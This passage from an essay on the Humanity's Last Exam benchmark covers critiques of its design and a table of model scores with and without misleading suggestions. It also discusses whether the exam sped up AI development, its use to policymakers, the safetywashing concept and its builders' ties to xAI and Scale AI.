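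The critique also suggests that the prize money may have encouraged questions that are "hard for hardness' sake". The FutureHouse audit gives this some support, since the dispute over the rarest noble gas depended on an odd reading of the question. To make the results more informative, the critique proposes using the question writers' explanations to identify the skills each question needs, such as recall, logical deduction or spatial reasoning. Each model would then get a score for each skill instead of a single percentage.

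Riemer and Peter similarly advise people who use AI at work to write their own tests, based on what they need the model to do, and to judge new models by those tests.

HLE does not measure how models respond to misleading suggestions. *XYEval* (2026) tested this by giving five models tasks from several benchmarks, first in their original form and then with misleading suggestions added. The table compares HLE with τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

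| Model | HLE, original (%) | HLE, with bad advice (%) | τ²-bench, original | τ²-bench, with bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 51.8 | 48.5 | 91.4 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 41.5 | 88.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.5 | 41.6 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 89.1 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43.6 | 38.5 | 85.6 | 53.8 |

All five models lost a larger share of their score on τ²-bench, a customer service test, than on HLE. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best HLE score and lost only 6% of it, but it lost more than a quarter of its τ²-bench score. Opus 4.8 scored six points lower on HLE but lost a much smaller share of its τ²-bench score. A company choosing a model to deal with confused customers would have learned little from the HLE scores.

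HLE can still be a good test of difficult academic questions. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, an Epoch AI podcast discussion among benchmark builders, Greg Burnham makes this point about GPQA, saying he is fairly sure that a high score carries over to other questions of the same kind. The mistake is to treat that score as evidence about all the work a scientist does.

The call for more useful benchmarks conflicts with the worry about acceleration. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter proposed that a real "last exam" should test whether an AI can teach a course, build software over a long period or persuade people to vote for a candidate. The reader also noted that such abilities "lead to extremely dangerous places". A benchmark that measured them well would be a more valuable target for developers than HLE, and optimizing for it would bring those abilities closer.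 On this view, HLE's narrowness is partly a safety feature, though nothing suggests its builders intended it as one.

### What developers would have done without HLE

HLE can't have caused the two advances behind the first big gains, because both were under way before it existed. OpenAI's o1 had prompted the builders to create HLE, and Google launched its Deep Research product before they published the questions. HLE probably also had little influence on the agent that OpenAI launched in February.

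The exam could have influenced later development, once developers knew that a high score would make headlines. But they had other targets. According to Burnham, GPQA dates from the end of 2023, before reasoning models in their current form were foreseeable. Scores jumped with o1, and he considers the benchmark saturated only from the winter of 2025. For most of HLE's first year, developers could have used GPQA to measure progress on hard science questions and FrontierMath to measure progress in mathematics.

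HLE would have been most valuable to developers once models were close to the top score on GPQA, around the end of 2025, but by then companies were turning to tests of coding and office work. Developers also have internal benchmarks, as one reply to Steiner suggests, so they may not need public ones to find a model's weaknesses. Another reply states flatly that a shortage of benchmarks does not hold back capabilities.

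These points make a large acceleration from HLE unlikely, though they don't rule out a small one. A private test can guide engineers just as well, but it can't bring a company publicity. If public rivalry leads companies to spend more than they otherwise would, a well-known exam adds to the pressure. Nobody has a good way to measure how much of that pressure came from HLE rather than from coding tests, sales or general competition between companies.

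### The case for measuring

The builders justify HLE mainly as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers, which is also their best reply to the charge of acceleration. A government that wants to regulate powerful models needs some way to recognize them. The replies to Steiner suggest that a law could take effect when models reach a certain score, and that people who predicted the score would gain credibility with those who had dismissed them.

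If developers would have used another test had HLE not existed, policymakers could have used that test too, and HLE deserves little credit as well as little blame. Defenders can answer that companies already know a good deal about their own models from internal tests, while outsiders depend on public ones. An additional public benchmark should therefore help outsiders more than companies. This is the best argument for HLE, and it is stronger for scores that outsiders can reproduce than for a company's own with-tools results.

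Governments may not act on such information. On the EA Forum, MichaelDickens doubted that benchmark results work as alarm bells, because people in power tend to ignore the warnings that follow. He guessed that politicians care more about obvious abilities, such as writing good code, but added that he isn't involved in those conversations. One LessWrong commenter suggested asking politicians and their staff which test result would change their minds, but another doubted that they could predict this well. The policy case for HLE would be much stronger with an example of a decision that its scores had changed.

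Benchmark builders also defend measurement in general. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, asks critics to imagine having no benchmarks at all. He says that if every other test were saturated, the team with the only unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. Someone would probably have built a test like HLE eventually. But if a hard test is that valuable when the others are saturated, developers will benefit from it too.

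### The Center's own standard

The Center for AI Safety had already published a paper on a closely related problem, "safetywashing," which means presenting progress in general capabilities as progress in safety. The researchers combined several capability benchmarks into an overall score for each model and checked how closely results on safety benchmarks correlated with it. If scores on a supposed safety benchmark rise whenever models become more capable, work on that benchmark may add little to safety beyond what capability gains would bring anyway. The researchers advised focusing on safety problems that greater capability alone would not solve.

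HLE is openly a test of general capability, and a higher score doesn't make a model safer. Scale AI still lists Phan and colleagues' paper under "Safety, Evaluation and Alignment" as well as "Reasoning", and the safety label is the closest thing here to safetywashing. The exam's builders never presented higher accuracy as an improvement in safety, so the accusation doesn't fit their own description of the exam.

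*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the safetywashing paper, distinguishes two uses of benchmarks. The authors accept that diagnostic benchmarks, which measure whether models have reached some level of ability, are important. They criticize "hill-climbing" benchmarks, which researchers try to optimize.

HLE's creators can reasonably call it diagnostic, because they meant it to show how far models were from expert level. But they don't control how other people use it. Chai and colleagues made it their goal to lead on HLE, and the human-centered critique is based on the assumption that the purpose of a harder benchmark is to give developers a new target.

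The correlation test doesn't settle whether the exam accelerates AI development either, because a benchmark can track capabilities closely without speeding up their growth. In a reply under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, one of the post's authors also cautions that the correlations depend on which models and capability benchmarks the researchers choose, and do not establish causation.

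Calibration error is the part of HLE that most plausibly measures something other than capability, since a weak model can in principle be well calibrated. But the reported error can fall simply because accuracy rises. A measure closer to the Center's own advice would test whether models are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, whatever their accuracy.

### The builders' ties to AI companies

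Hendrycks began advising Elon Musk on AI safety when Musk founded xAI in 2023. According to TIME, Hendrycks expected Musk's resources to make xAI a leading company and wanted to help make its systems as safe as possible. He took a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest.

Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024, between the main deadline for submitting HLE questions and the exam's release. Fortune (2024) quotes him as joking that this role paid twelve times as much as the one at xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1". SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor page from an AI conference in Singapore, still listed him as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025, three months after the release. He has since said that he no longer advises AI companies.

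The payments were too small to matter, but an adviser could still be biased toward a company because he believes in its plans or values his access to its founder. Three months after that listing, xAI gave HLE more prominence than any other company had. But there is no evidence that the connection helped xAI's models. Grok 2 scored 3.8% in the builders' first tests, near the bottom of the table, and xAI itself ran the tests that produced Grok 4's launch scores.

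Scale AI has a more direct interest, because it sells training data and evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. An exam that leading models fail helps advertise a need for expert knowledge, which is part of what the company sells. Scale AI also found reviewers for the exam through Outlier, its own platform for hiring experts. Fortune noted that Scale AI also benefited from Hendrycks's connections throughout the AI industry and his closeness to Musk, who had just gained influence with the incoming Trump administration.

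Scale AI also has a reason to be fair, since developers would have little use for rankings they didn't trust. The public questions limit favoritism too, because anyone can run them and compare the result with the leaderboard. But only the exam's builders can say whether models do worse on the private questions, and some of the companies with the most to lose from the answer are potential customers of Scale AI.
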